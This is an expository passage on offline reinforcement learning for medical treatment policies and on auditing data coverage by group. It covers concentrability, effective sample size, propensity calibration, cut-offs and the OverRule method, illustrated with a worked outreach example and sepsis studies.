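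The conservative policy's estimated value was 0.73, or 0.74 with an extra reward for improving vital signs, compared with 0.57 for behaviour cloning and 0.50 for the physicians. These gains may be partly an artefact, because the researchers calculated the physicians' value from actual outcomes but the others from a fitted model. Behaviour cloning copies the physicians, so its higher score is odd.

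In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested similar policies outside the logs. They trained the policies on 80% of a dataset of 11,585 patients, then ran them on 98 digital twins, which are simulated patients with physiology calibrated to real ones. They checked how often each policy kept blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure within safe limits.

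| Policy | Estimated value from the logs | Met the safety limits on the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 44% |
| Unconstrained Q-network | Excluded for overestimation | 22% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 35% |
| Yu and colleagues' own method | 0.87 | 48% |

The unconstrained network did worst, as expected. Conservative Q-learning also did worse than the clinicians on the twins, although its results had appeared much better than theirs in the logs. Yu and colleagues strengthened the penalty for patients where their model's uncertainty was higher, and their method came out ahead. With 98 twins, though, the difference between 48% and 44% is only about four simulated patients.

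Researchers disagree about whether pessimistic methods are too cautious on medical data or not cautious enough. Yan (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argues that conservative Q-learning imitates clinicians' actions and so limits the discovery of better long-term treatment. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reports that another standard method, implicit Q-learning, collapses into behaviour cloning on sepsis records. Wanjari's alternative penalises actions that are far from recorded ones, and raises one measure of agreement with clinicians from 75% to 86.4%, but higher agreement is weak evidence that a policy improves on clinicians' decisions. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a conservative policy may still put high values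 on actions with little support in the data. Both problems can occur because researchers choose how strong to make the penalty.

### The concentrability coefficient

How well a pessimistic method can do depends on how well the log covers the policy it should find. The usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, C = max d(s, a)/μ(s, a), where d is how often the policy would produce a combination of case s and action a, and μ is how often the log contains it. When C is 1, the log contains every combination as often as the policy would produce it.

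Under the policy that visits everyone, visits to group A would make up 2,000 of 2,500 cases, or 0.8. In the log they make up 1,000, or 0.4, so the ratio is 2. Visits to group B would make up 0.2 of cases but are 0.004 of the log, so the ratio is 50. The coefficient is the larger ratio, 50. It measures how skewed the records are but not how many there are, which is one reason analysts also compute an effective sample size.

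Many older guarantees for value learning need all-policy coverage, meaning that the coefficient must be moderate for every possible policy. In the outreach log, the worst case over all policies is 50, because one possible policy visits everyone. Pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage, meaning that the log must cover the policy they are compared with, usually the best one, whose coefficient is C\*. If calls are better for group B, the best policy visits A and phones B, and C\* is 2. If visits are better for B, C\* is 50. The analyst cannot tell from the log which is true, and so does not know C\*.

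*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why single-policy coverage is enough. A bad action with few records does little harm, because the penalty keeps the learned policy from choosing it. The guaranteed bound on the loss depends only on how much the method underestimates the best policy, so the loss comes from good actions with few records. Visits are one of these actions if they really are better for group B.

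For single decisions, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected loss against the best policy is at most about √(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N, where N is the number of records and S is the number of kinds of case, leaving out constants and logarithms. No method can do much better in the worst case. If past staff nearly always chose the best action, C\* is close to 1, the first term nearly vanishes and the loss falls in proportion to 1/N. Otherwise it falls in proportion to 1/√N. With two kinds of case and 2,500 records, the first term is about 0.03 when C\* is 2 and 0.20 when it is 50.

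These figures show only how the loss scales. The constant in the proof's penalty is so large that the penalty would exceed 4 even for the 1,000 visits in group A, on a scale where success rates cannot exceed 1.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, answer the same question for sequences of decisions. To come within ε of the best policy over H steps with high probability, their pessimistic method needs a number of records proportional to H⁴SC\*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. A C\* of 50 therefore requires 25 times as many records as a C\* of 2, and halving the allowed error requires four times as many. They also prove a matching lower limit for a slightly refined version of the coefficient, so in the worst case no algorithm could succeed with far fewer records.

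Both theorems assume that the log records everything relevant about each case, and both bound a loss averaged over the whole population. Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof sets aside rare kinds of case because they hardly affect this average. This is a serious limitation for a small group. If visits succeed 70% of the time in group B, phoning everyone there lowers the group's success rate by 10 percentage points, but lowers the average over all 2,500 members by only two.

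### When the outcomes hardly matter

Pessimism can keep a policy so close to the data that the reward hardly matters. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, mostly for simulated robots, such as one that had to hop forward without falling over. Besides the true reward, they used three wrong ones: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Policies trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

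This worked because each recording ended when the robot fell. A pessimistic method avoids situations that the data do not cover, so it kept the robot upright. The researchers call this a positive bias in the data. For a different robot, every recording lasted exactly 1,000 steps, and training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also generally led to worse results on datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour, because there were more ways to stay within the data and only the true reward distinguished the good ones.

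Li, Misra and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against what the user wants, and that even the right reward would not then lead to the right behaviour. Logs of unequal decisions could well have this problem. Suppose someone reversed every outcome in the outreach log, so that members who stayed out of hospital counted as admitted and vice versa. The cautious learner's advice for group A depends on what happened to the members, so it would switch from visits to calls. In group B it would still recommend calls, even with outcomes that were the opposite of the truth, because the lower end would be 0.108 for visits and 0.358 for calls.

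The researchers recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check on offline methods. An auditor could run the same check for each group. If a recommendation stays the same after training on wrong outcomes, it probably comes from the pattern of past decisions.

### Higher averages and wider gaps

Good coverage does not guarantee that a learned policy treats groups equally well. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied 320,120 records of messages reminding patients to pick up prescriptions. The policy chose among 12 sending times, and the reward was whether the patient picked up the medicine. In the data, the pickup rate was 73% for women and 69% for men. Under a policy trained only to raise the average reward, the estimated rates were 80% and 73%. Both groups gained, but the gap grew from four percentage points to seven.

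The researchers also turned three standard classification datasets into decision problems, with a reward for choosing the correct label. When the logged choices were random, the two groups' average rewards differed by at most about two percentage points. After training, the gaps were between 8 and 17 points. In student records, for example, average rewards for the two groups, defined by parents' education, rose from 24% and 22% to 69% and 56%. Random logging tries every action equally often in both groups, so differences in how actions were chosen in the past cannot explain these gaps. Maximising an average does not require equal gains for both groups, so most of the improvement may go to the group where gains are easiest to get.

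Their remedy maximises the average reward while keeping the gap between groups below a limit ε. Whenever the gap exceeds the limit during training, the method gives more weight to the group that is doing worse. For the prescription reminders, this produced estimated rates of 79% for women and 75% for men, which brought the gap back to four points and hardly changed the average. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if the adjustment becomes too strong, the weight on the better-off group can turn negative, and training then harms that group to close the gap.

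Being cautious about the gap can also reduce reward. An earlier method called RobinHood is designed to guarantee with high probability that the gap is within the limit. On a drug-use dataset of 1,876 people with a strict limit, its average reward was between 0.12 and 0.20, while unconstrained training reached about 0.5. Choosing at random among the four actions would have earned about 0.25.

Thin records make a gap limit harder to apply, because the learner first has to estimate how each group would do. Suppose the outreach plan scored actions by the lower ends of their intervals, chose one action for each group, and required the two groups' scores to be within 15 percentage points of each other. Visiting group A and phoning group B would fail, with scores of 0.774 and 0.556. Visiting everyone would fail by more, because visits to group B score only 0.397. The only policy that would meet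 the limit is to phone everyone, which takes visits away from group A without giving any to group B.

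## Measuring coverage for each group

A four-row table is enough to show that the outreach log has few visits to group B, but a hospital log with dozens of features and 25 possible treatments needs a more careful procedure. The auditor fixes the candidate policy and the groups, estimates the propensities, counts the cases where staff did what the policy would do, and computes importance weights. None of these steps uses the outcomes, so the auditor can finish them before looking at the outcomes.

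### Fixing the policy and the groups

Coverage depends on the candidate policy, so the auditor needs to measure it again whenever the policy changes. The auditor also needs to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes. An auditor who compares 20 groups after seeing the outcomes, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, should expect about one group to look unusual by chance. A dated list of groups guards against this, because readers can spot any group that the auditor added or dropped later.

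The list of groups should include intersections, such as rural members of group B. Suppose 200 of group B's 500 members are rural and all ten visits went to the other 300. The propensity of a visit in group B as a whole is still 2%, but the log contains no data on how rural members respond to visits.

It is hard to know how finely to divide the groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. These make 2,520 combinations, more than the number of members in the outreach plan. Larger groups therefore belong on the list too. If group A's 1,000 visits were spread over 200 intersections, each would have about five and seem poorly covered, although the group as a whole has plenty. The method in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for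 Subgroup Fairness* (2025) monitors both single groups and their intersections, because fair results at one level do not guarantee fair results at the other. Rule-based methods, such as the one in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019), can search for regions that nobody listed.

Some intersectional groups will contain very few people. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It omits six groups of women defined by race and age, including Hispanic women under 25, because each had fewer than eight people. Omitting them is reasonable when estimating a rate, because even in a group of eight, one person changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points. In a coverage audit, though, the small count is itself a finding, so the auditor should report the group as uncovered instead of dropping it.

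### Estimating the propensities

In the outreach log, the propensity of a visit is the share of each group's members who got one, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.02 in group B. Counting like this works only if there are few kinds of patient. With dozens of features, hardly any two patients are alike, so analysts fit a model that predicts the action from those features.

*EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study, uses logistic regression, which works fairly well with little data but assumes a simple relation between the features and the choice. A neural network can fit complicated relations but is often overconfident. The nearest-neighbour method that Sun and Tang used is easy to inspect, because each estimate comes from a set of real patients, but someone has to decide what makes two patients similar.

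Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues compared such models in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018), using sepsis records with the usual 25 treatments. For each of 500 test cases, they found similar patients in held-out data and measured how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the treatments those patients got. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

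| Model | Organ failure score 0–4 | Score 5–9 | Score 10–13 | Score 14–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

All four models were less accurate for the sickest patients than for the mildest cases, and the neural network's error doubled. The sickest patients also had the fewest records, and a small social group could have the same problem. The comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because the reference also came from similar patients. But nearest neighbours also did better in a second test, which used patients' actual results as the reference. The researchers split the patients at random and used one half's records to estimate the other half's average result. The mean squared error was 2.48 with nearest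 neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network.

Small errors in the propensities can have large effects. In a simulated navigation task with five possible moves and 15 steps, Raghu and colleagues found that an average error of only 0.06 in the estimated propensities could make a policy's estimated value wrong by more than 50%.

### Checking calibration within each group

A propensity model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, staff should have visited about 20% of the members to whom it gives a 20% chance of a visit. Sun and Tang chose their model's settings by how well it ranked the likely treatments, and they note that no standard for judging such models is widely accepted. Computing weights requires more than good ranking, because halving every estimated probability of a visit would leave the ranking unchanged but double the weight of every visited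 member.

A model can also be well calibrated overall and badly wrong for one group. If an analyst leaves group membership out of the outreach model and no other feature reveals it, the model gives everyone a 40.4% chance of a visit, because 1,010 of the 2,500 members got one. Its predicted total of 1,010 visits is exactly right, but it predicts 202 visits in group B, where there were ten, and 808 in group A, where there were 1,000. A nearest-neighbour model could make the same mistake, because most of a group B member's neighbours may come from group A. The propensity model is meant to describe what staff did, so it should include group membership even if the candidate policy is not allowed to use it.

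Fitting a separate model for each group avoids this mistake but leaves less data for each model. With ten visits among 500 members in group B, the 95% Wilson interval for the true propensity is 1.1% to 3.6%. The weight of a visited member, nominally 50, could therefore be from 27 to 92. In group A, it is between 1.9 and 2.1. *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (2017) warns that a cut-off for extreme weights can fail to separate real differences in treatment from this kind of estimation error.

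The opposite mistake is to estimate a small positive propensity for something staff never did. Logistic regression never gives exactly zero, and some analysts also set a minimum value. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, raise very small propensities to about 0.0001. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) points out that people with an estimated propensity above zero may still fall outside the area of overlap.

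According to Ma and colleagues in *Testing Limited Overlap*, analysts commonly plot a histogram of the estimated propensities to see how limited the overlap is. An auditor should draw one for each group, because a small group may be barely visible in a plot of the whole population.

### Counting the matching cases

Next, the auditor counts the logged cases in each group in which staff took the action that the candidate policy would take. This count doesn't require a propensity model, so it is a useful way to check one. For the policy that visits everyone, the logged action matches for 1,000 of the 2,000 members in group A and 10 of the 500 in group B.

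In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) measure coverage for rules about when patients should leave intensive care. At each 12-hour step, they identify the patients whose care so far fits the rule, then report the number and share of them whom staff next treated as the rule prescribes. They recommend reading the number and share together because a high share may come from a small and unusual set of patients.

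Even with many patients, a high share of agreement between staff and the rule can be misleading if one action is much more common than the other. Suppose that 1,000 patients are in intensive care, staff discharge 50 of them, and the rule would discharge a different 50. Staff and the rule agree about the 900 patients whom both would keep, so the share is 90%. But staff discharged none of the patients whom the rule would discharge, so the records contain no evidence about how those patients would fare if discharged. Simha and colleagues therefore also compute their figures separately for each action.

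The number of matches also depends on how finely the auditor divides the actions. Pei and colleagues used 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses at one hospital but only the five vasopressor levels at another. Merging categories produces more matches, but the matching patients may have received quite different treatment.

### Weights and effective sample size

The importance weight of a logged case is the candidate policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by that action's propensity. Under the policy that visits everyone, a visited member of group A has a weight of 1/0.5, or 2. A visited member of group B has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, and so represents 50 people. Members who got a call have a weight of zero because the policy would never call them.

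The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

For group B, the weights add up to 500 and their squares to 25,000, so the effective sample size is 250,000 / 25,000, or 10.

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Matching cases | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 50 | 50 |
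| Sum of weights | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000 | 10 | 216 |
| As a share of members | 50% | 2% | 8.6% |

An auditor who saw only the pooled effective sample size of 216 would have no reason to suspect that group B's results depend on ten people. This problem is easier to miss in smaller groups. If group B had 50 members and one visit, the pooled figure would be 647, or 32% of all members, even though one person would represent all of group B.

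The average weight is another useful check. If the propensities are right and the records cover the policy, the weights in each group should average about 1. When all ten visits go to the 300 members of group B who live in town, the average is 1.67 for them and 0 for the 200 rural members. With the model that ignores group membership, every visited member has a weight of about 2.5, and the average in group B is only 0.05. That model also gives a pooled effective sample size of 1,010, so a good figure may only mean that the propensities are wrong. (Analysts can also check covariate balance, meaning whether the weighted cases resemble the whole group on recorded features.)

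Researchers often cap large weights to stop a few cases from dominating. *EHR-MPC* caps each step's ratio at 10. In the outreach log, this cap would reduce group B's weights from 50 to 10 and raise the pooled effective sample size from 216 to 882 without adding any records. It would also cut group B's share of the total weight from 20% to less than 5%, so the result would mostly describe group A. An auditor should therefore compute the figures before capping and report how many weights the cap changed.

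### Why long sequences are worse

When a policy makes several decisions, a person's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the outreach plan chose again each month with the same propensities, independently of earlier choices. After five months, only about 63 of the 2,000 members of group A would have received a visit every month, each with a weight of 32. After ten months, only about two would have, each with a weight of 1,024. In group B, probably nobody would have received a visit in both of the first two months.

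A candidate policy that chooses actions at random can avoid weights of zero, but small differences between its probabilities and the staff's still compound over many steps. Suppose staff choose between two treatments with equal probability and the candidate policy chooses them with probabilities of 70% and 30%. At each step, the candidate policy's probability divided by the staff's is 1.4 or 0.6, and the average squared ratio is 1.16. In a large sample, the effective sample size after H steps is about the number of patients divided by 1.16ᴴ. This is about 15% of the number of patients after 13 steps and 5% after 20.

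*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as variance that grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods that fit a value model avoid the problem, but someone has to choose their settings.

Sun and Tang show the effect on real records by dividing the same intensive-care stays into steps of different lengths. For policies trained and tested with the same step length, the effective sample size was about 48 with one-hour steps, 81 with two-hour steps, 162 with four-hour steps and 306 with eight-hour steps. These figures differ partly because Sun and Tang required a higher minimum effective sample size when selecting policies with longer steps (from 40 up to 275). But the largest value among all candidates also rose, from about 80 for one-hour steps to more than 350 for eight-hour steps.

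### The sepsis evaluation experiment

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether weighting methods could evaluate a policy for treating sepsis. They randomly split their patients into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%) 50 times. Each time, they grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, learned a policy from the training set, and estimated its value on the 3,855 test patients. The learned policy always chose one treatment in each state, so a patient had a weight above zero only if the doctors' treatment matched the policy's choice at every step.

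On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout their stay. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives the clinicians and the policy fewer chances to disagree. The results therefore came from less than 1% of the patients and contained little information about long stays.

The researchers then tried the policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state. No policy with one fixed choice per state can be closer to past practice, yet this one matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps. The learned policy's unusual advice therefore did not fully explain the thin coverage.

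Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but each is just the number of patients with non-zero weights. The formula above gives a smaller number than this count unless all the non-zero weights are equal, in which case the two match. In the outreach log, 1,010 members have non-zero weights, but the pooled effective sample size is 216. For the learned sepsis policy, the formula would give at most 25.

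The researchers used four weighting methods to compare the learned policy with the doctors' own, with random treatment, and with never giving fluids or vasopressors. The two methods that did not divide by the sum of the weights gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Of the other two, one used a fitted model to make its estimates less variable. It favoured the learned policy, but the model's overestimates carried over into its results. The learned policy showed no advantage under the remaining method, which used no model.

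With that last method, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The estimate for this policy relied only on patients who got neither fluids nor vasopressors, since all others had a weight of zero, and these untreated patients were at low risk to begin with. Weighting could not correct for this because hardly any severely ill patients went untreated. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same artefact and reports no such estimates for its own sepsis policy.

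The experiment did not divide patients by sex or race, and the 25 matching patients are too few to divide that way. About 44% of Sun and Tang's sepsis patients were women. If the same share held among the 25, 11 would be women, and a group that made up 5% of the population would have about one patient.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend always looking at the distribution of the weights, keeping policies close to what doctors do, and considering policies that give some probability to several treatments. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows similar advice by building policies from the treatments doctors most often choose for each type of patient. It notes that even a change in how often patients switch treatments may break the overlap condition.

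Policies that mix actions raise the effective sample size, but the increase can be misleading. Suppose the outreach policy visits a random 10% of group B and calls the rest. The weights are then 5 for visits and 0.92 for calls, and the effective sample size rises from 10 to 377. Nearly all of the increase comes from calls, and the evidence about visits still comes from the same ten people. The auditor therefore also needs the number of matching cases for each action.

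### What newer studies report

Studies from 2026 still find very small effective sample sizes. Pei and colleagues evaluated a sepsis policy in which a language model proposes treatments and a value model chooses among them. On 500 test patients, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. They report an improvement over clinicians, but any correction based on the weights depends heavily on about two patients.

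A separate network that only imitated the clinicians did hardly better, with an effective sample size of 2.46. Pei and colleagues attribute this to small differences at each step that build up over a stay. The weights compared this network with the model used to estimate the propensities, which learned from the same clinicians. The researchers had also made the imitator favor the most likely treatments more strongly. Some of the apparent lack of coverage therefore comes from differences between the two models and may not reflect gaps in the records.

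Coverage can be poor even when sequences are short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, learned policies for preventing blood clots from the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Each patient had only two decisions, with six possible treatments, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of patients. The two rarest treatments had gone to 1.7% and 2.5% of patients. Adjusting the reward for how ill patients were at the start produced a policy with an effective sample size equal to 2.5% of patients, which shows that coverage depends heavily on the candidate policy.

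The largest weight in Rhee's data was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The product of two ratios can only be that large if at least one estimated propensity was below about one in 30 million. Fewer than 45,000 patients are too few to estimate such a small probability precisely, so the propensity model was probably wrong for some of them. The average weight should be about 1, but this patient alone would raise it to more than 20 billion, which also points to an error.

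### Choosing a cut-off

The best-known cut-off is a propensity of 0.1. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues looked for the subset of people for whom an analyst can estimate a treatment's average effect most precisely. They found that dropping everyone with a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9 approximates this subset well for many distributions. Their 2009 published version calls this a "rule of thumb".

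The cut-off of 0.1 is a convention, and reliability does not change suddenly at that point. With 25 treatments, the average propensity is 0.04, so the rule would exclude most of them in every state. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) tries cut-offs of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 to cover the established rules. Visits to group B, with a propensity of 0.02, would pass the cut-off of 0.01 and fail the other three.

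Using the cut-off to remove people can defeat the purpose of an audit. With a cut-off of 0.1, the auditor would drop all 500 members of group B and report good coverage for everyone left. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, objects that fixed cut-offs discard people for whom treatment may matter most. In Dorn's application, trimming removes 18% of the sample, although the resulting bias is only an estimated 5% of the effect. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) adds that trimming complicates the statistics for those who remain, because the data determine who is removed.

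Overlap weighting, a gentler alternative, weights each treated person by one minus the propensity and each untreated person by the propensity. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out that if the treatment works differently for different people, the results of both methods no longer describe the whole population. In the outreach log, overlap weighting would remove nobody but would reduce group B's share of the total weight from 20% to 1.9%. It is safer to use a cut-off to flag a group for attention and keep its members in the report.

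Cut-offs for the effective sample size are also conventions. Rhee uses 10% of the number of patients. By that standard, group A passes with 50% and group B fails with 2%. The pooled figure of 8.6% also fails, which would rule out the policy even for group A, which has ample data. The ratio also doesn't reflect the size of the log. With ten times as many records gathered in the same way, group B would have an effective sample size of 100, but its ratio would still be 2%.

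The plan could instead base the cut-off on the precision it needs. To estimate a success rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs about 81 equally weighted cases. Group B has ten, which gives a margin of error of about 28 points. This calculation accounts only for chance, but it does link the cut-off to the precision the decision requires.

The auditor should set the cut-off before seeing the estimated values. Sun and Tang found that the policies with the highest estimated values tended to have the smallest effective sample sizes, so lowering the required minimum would have made the chosen policy look better. They set their minimums by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

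For a second hospital, Pei and colleagues set their limits in advance. At every time step, the effective sample size had to be at least ten and at least 10% of the patients in the check, and no patient could carry more than 10% of the weight. To meet these limits, the researchers blended each candidate policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour, so the results describe the blend, not the original policy. They applied the limits to all patients together. If the limits were applied to group B alone, the policy of visiting everyone would just meet the minimum of ten and the limit on any one person's weight, but it would fall far short of the effective sample size of 50 that the 10% rule requires.

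## Finding poorly covered regions that nobody named in advance

An auditor's list of groups can omit a poorly covered region because nobody thought to include it. From here on, suppose that 120 of group B's 500 members live in rural districts (instead of the earlier 200) and that care workers never visited them. All ten visits went to the other 380 members, and group B's average propensity of 2% again does not show the gap.

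This gap limits what anyone can learn about the policy that visits everyone. Suppose visits succeed 7 times in 10 among the 380, as they did in the log. Group B's success rate would then be 53.2% (266/500) if visits kept none of the 120 rural members out of hospital, and 77.2% (386/500) if they kept all of them out. Without some assumption about the rural members, this range can't be narrowed using the log. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the range's width of 24 percentage points is the rural share of group B.

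The range includes 60%, the success rate of phone calls in group B, so the log doesn't show whether visiting everyone there would beat calling everyone. Visits would do better if they kept more than 34 of the 120 rural members (28%) out of hospital, and someone who knows the districts might be willing to assume they would. The range also doesn't account for chance variation in the results of the ten visits. Replacing their success rate of 0.7 with the ends of its 95% interval (0.397 and 0.892) widens the range to about 30% to 92%.

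*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) computes ranges like this for policies that change how much of a treatment people get. In one of its simulations, nobody received less than 4 units, and the policy cuts everyone's amount by 20% or 30%. With a 30% cut, a person who got 5 units would get 3.5, which is less than anyone in the data received.

### Regions with no records at all

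The rural members appear in the log 120 times, but always with a phone call. Other regions contain no people, and a propensity model can easily miss them because it returns a probability for any combination of features. Suppose staff visited half of the members over 80 and half of those who had just joined, but no new member was over 80. The model would probably give a new member aged 85 a 50% chance of a visit, well above any usual cut-off, even though the log has no visits or calls to anyone like her. Such gaps matter once the plan applies its policy to people who aren't in the log.

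Oberst, Johansson and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* with measurements of iris flowers. They treated two species as two treatment groups, left out a third species, and looked for the region where the two groups overlapped. One method they tried, MaxBox from *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference*, looks for the largest box that contains only cases with acceptable propensities. The box it found included several flowers of the omitted species.

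A propensity model can also miss the rural gap. Suppose group A has 400 rural members and care workers visited half of them. A logistic regression with terms for group and district, but no interaction term, would give rural members of group B about a 2% chance of a visit. With a cut-off of 1%, they would count as covered.

### How OverRule works

Oberst and colleagues propose an algorithm called OverRule, which counts a case as covered only if it meets two conditions. It must lie inside the support of the data, meaning the part of the feature space where the logged cases are. It must also have a high enough propensity for the relevant actions. In symbols, the covered region for a candidate policy π is

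S ∩ {x : p(a | x) > ε for every action a with π(a | x) > 0},

where S is the smallest region that contains at least a share α of the logged cases, and ε is the propensity cut-off.

A study that compares treatments needs every treatment to pass the cut-off, but checking a candidate policy involves only the actions that the policy might take.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. It scatters artificial cases evenly over all possible feature values and mixes them with the real ones. It then looks for a rule that accepts at least a share α of the real cases and as few artificial cases as possible. The share of artificial cases that the rule accepts estimates how much space it takes up.
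2. It fits a propensity model, of any type, to the real cases inside the support.
3. It labels each of these cases as covered if every action the policy might take has an estimated propensity of at least ε, and as uncovered otherwise.
4. It looks for a second rule that accepts at least a share β of the covered cases and as few uncovered cases as possible.

In steps 1 and 4, a program learns to separate two kinds of labelled examples. Both are classification problems, so standard rule-learning methods can solve them. A penalty on each extra condition keeps the rules short. The rules combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and a clinician or manager can read them. A propensity cut-off alone removes people by their score and leaves unclear who they are, as *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) points out.

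For the policy that visits everyone, with ε at 0.01 and an accurate propensity model, the second rule might be "in group A, or not rural". With ε at the usual 0.1, it would be "in group A", because nobody in group B has a propensity that high. The report would then flag all of group B without singling out the rural districts, so the search is worth running with several values of ε.

The choice of α matters for small groups too. The 120 rural members of group B make up 4.8% of the log. If α is 0.95, the support rule may leave out up to 5% of the cases, so it could leave out all 120 to save space. They would then count as uncovered even for phone calls, although the log has plenty of calls to them. At 0.98 or above, which the researchers recommend for finding gaps, the rule can leave out at most 50 people.

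### What the experiments found

To measure OverRule's accuracy, the researchers needed data in which they knew the covered region. They used a randomised trial of job training in the United States, to which earlier researchers had added people from outside the trial. Nobody outside the trial got the training, so its participants can serve as the covered region. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of covered people and the share of uncovered people that a method identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

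| Method | Balanced accuracy | Uncovered people called covered | Covered people called uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity model (logistic regression) | 0.96 | 10% | 9% |
| OverRule, using that model | 0.88 | 15% | 9% |
| MaxBox, using that model | 0.80 | 4% | 35% |

Readable rules seem to lower accuracy by eight points, but the true loss may be smaller. Error rates of 10% and 9% imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.90, so the 0.96 probably comes from a different cut-off or scoring method. With a nearest-neighbour propensity model, accuracy fell by only one point, from 0.90 to 0.89, though the rules needed about 40 conditions instead of 21. In an audit, calling an uncovered person covered is usually the worse mistake. MaxBox made it least often, but it also rejected a third of the people the data do cover.

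The second experiment used insurance claims from patients who got opioids after surgery. The researchers compared high doses with lower ones, split at the 85th percentile. OverRule's rules covered 27% of patients and agreed with the propensity model's labels with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. MaxBox covered 17%, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

Two surgeons and a fourth-year medical student predicted which patients would be in the covered region before reading the rules. They expected patients who had had musculoskeletal or heart surgery. OverRule found both groups, while MaxBox found only the musculoskeletal patients. One rule puzzled the reviewers because it divided heart patients by whether they had also had urinary procedures. They later explained part of it by noting that hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures. They struggled with a version that described the uncovered patients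 because it contained too many double negatives. This is a drawback for an audit, which is mostly about those patients.

This review shows that the rules made clinical sense, but it couldn't establish that they were correct because nobody knew the true covered region. The size of the region also depended on the settings. In a second run with stricter requirements on how many cases had to be kept, the rules covered 36% of patients.

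The third experiment tested a candidate policy on about 65,000 patients with urinary tract infections at two academic medical centres. The policy followed clinical guidelines for uncomplicated infections in women. It chose one of two first-line antibiotics, or a third drug if recent use or resistance ruled out both. The rules covered 64% of the patients. To check them, the researchers separately selected 14,000 patients to whom the guidelines clearly apply, such as women aged 18 to 55 who were not pregnant and had no catheter. The rules covered 96% of these patients, which implies they covered about 56% of everyone else. An infectious-disease specialist found that the rules mainly described outpatients and uncomplicated hospital cases, where doctors follow the guidelines.

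To test whether OverRule would find a known gap, the researchers also removed all men with an irregular heartbeat, about 5% of the total, from a sample of 5,000 of these patients. With α at 0.98 or 0.99, the final rules identified the gap in only 62% of runs. At 0.97, the best setting, they did so in 88%. The algorithm also produced many rules of little use. In one run, 17 of 23 rules excluded no actual patient. One of these excluded pregnant veterans, and their absence from the data makes sense when 80% of the veterans are men. Most of the 17 excluded pairs of rare features, such as two uncommon drugs, that happened never to occur together.

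Before this test, the researchers dropped every yes-or-no feature that fewer than 1% of patients had, along with 850 patients who had one of them. This made the computation manageable and the planted gap easier to find. An auditor who did the same could delete a small group from the data before the search began.

### Shallow trees

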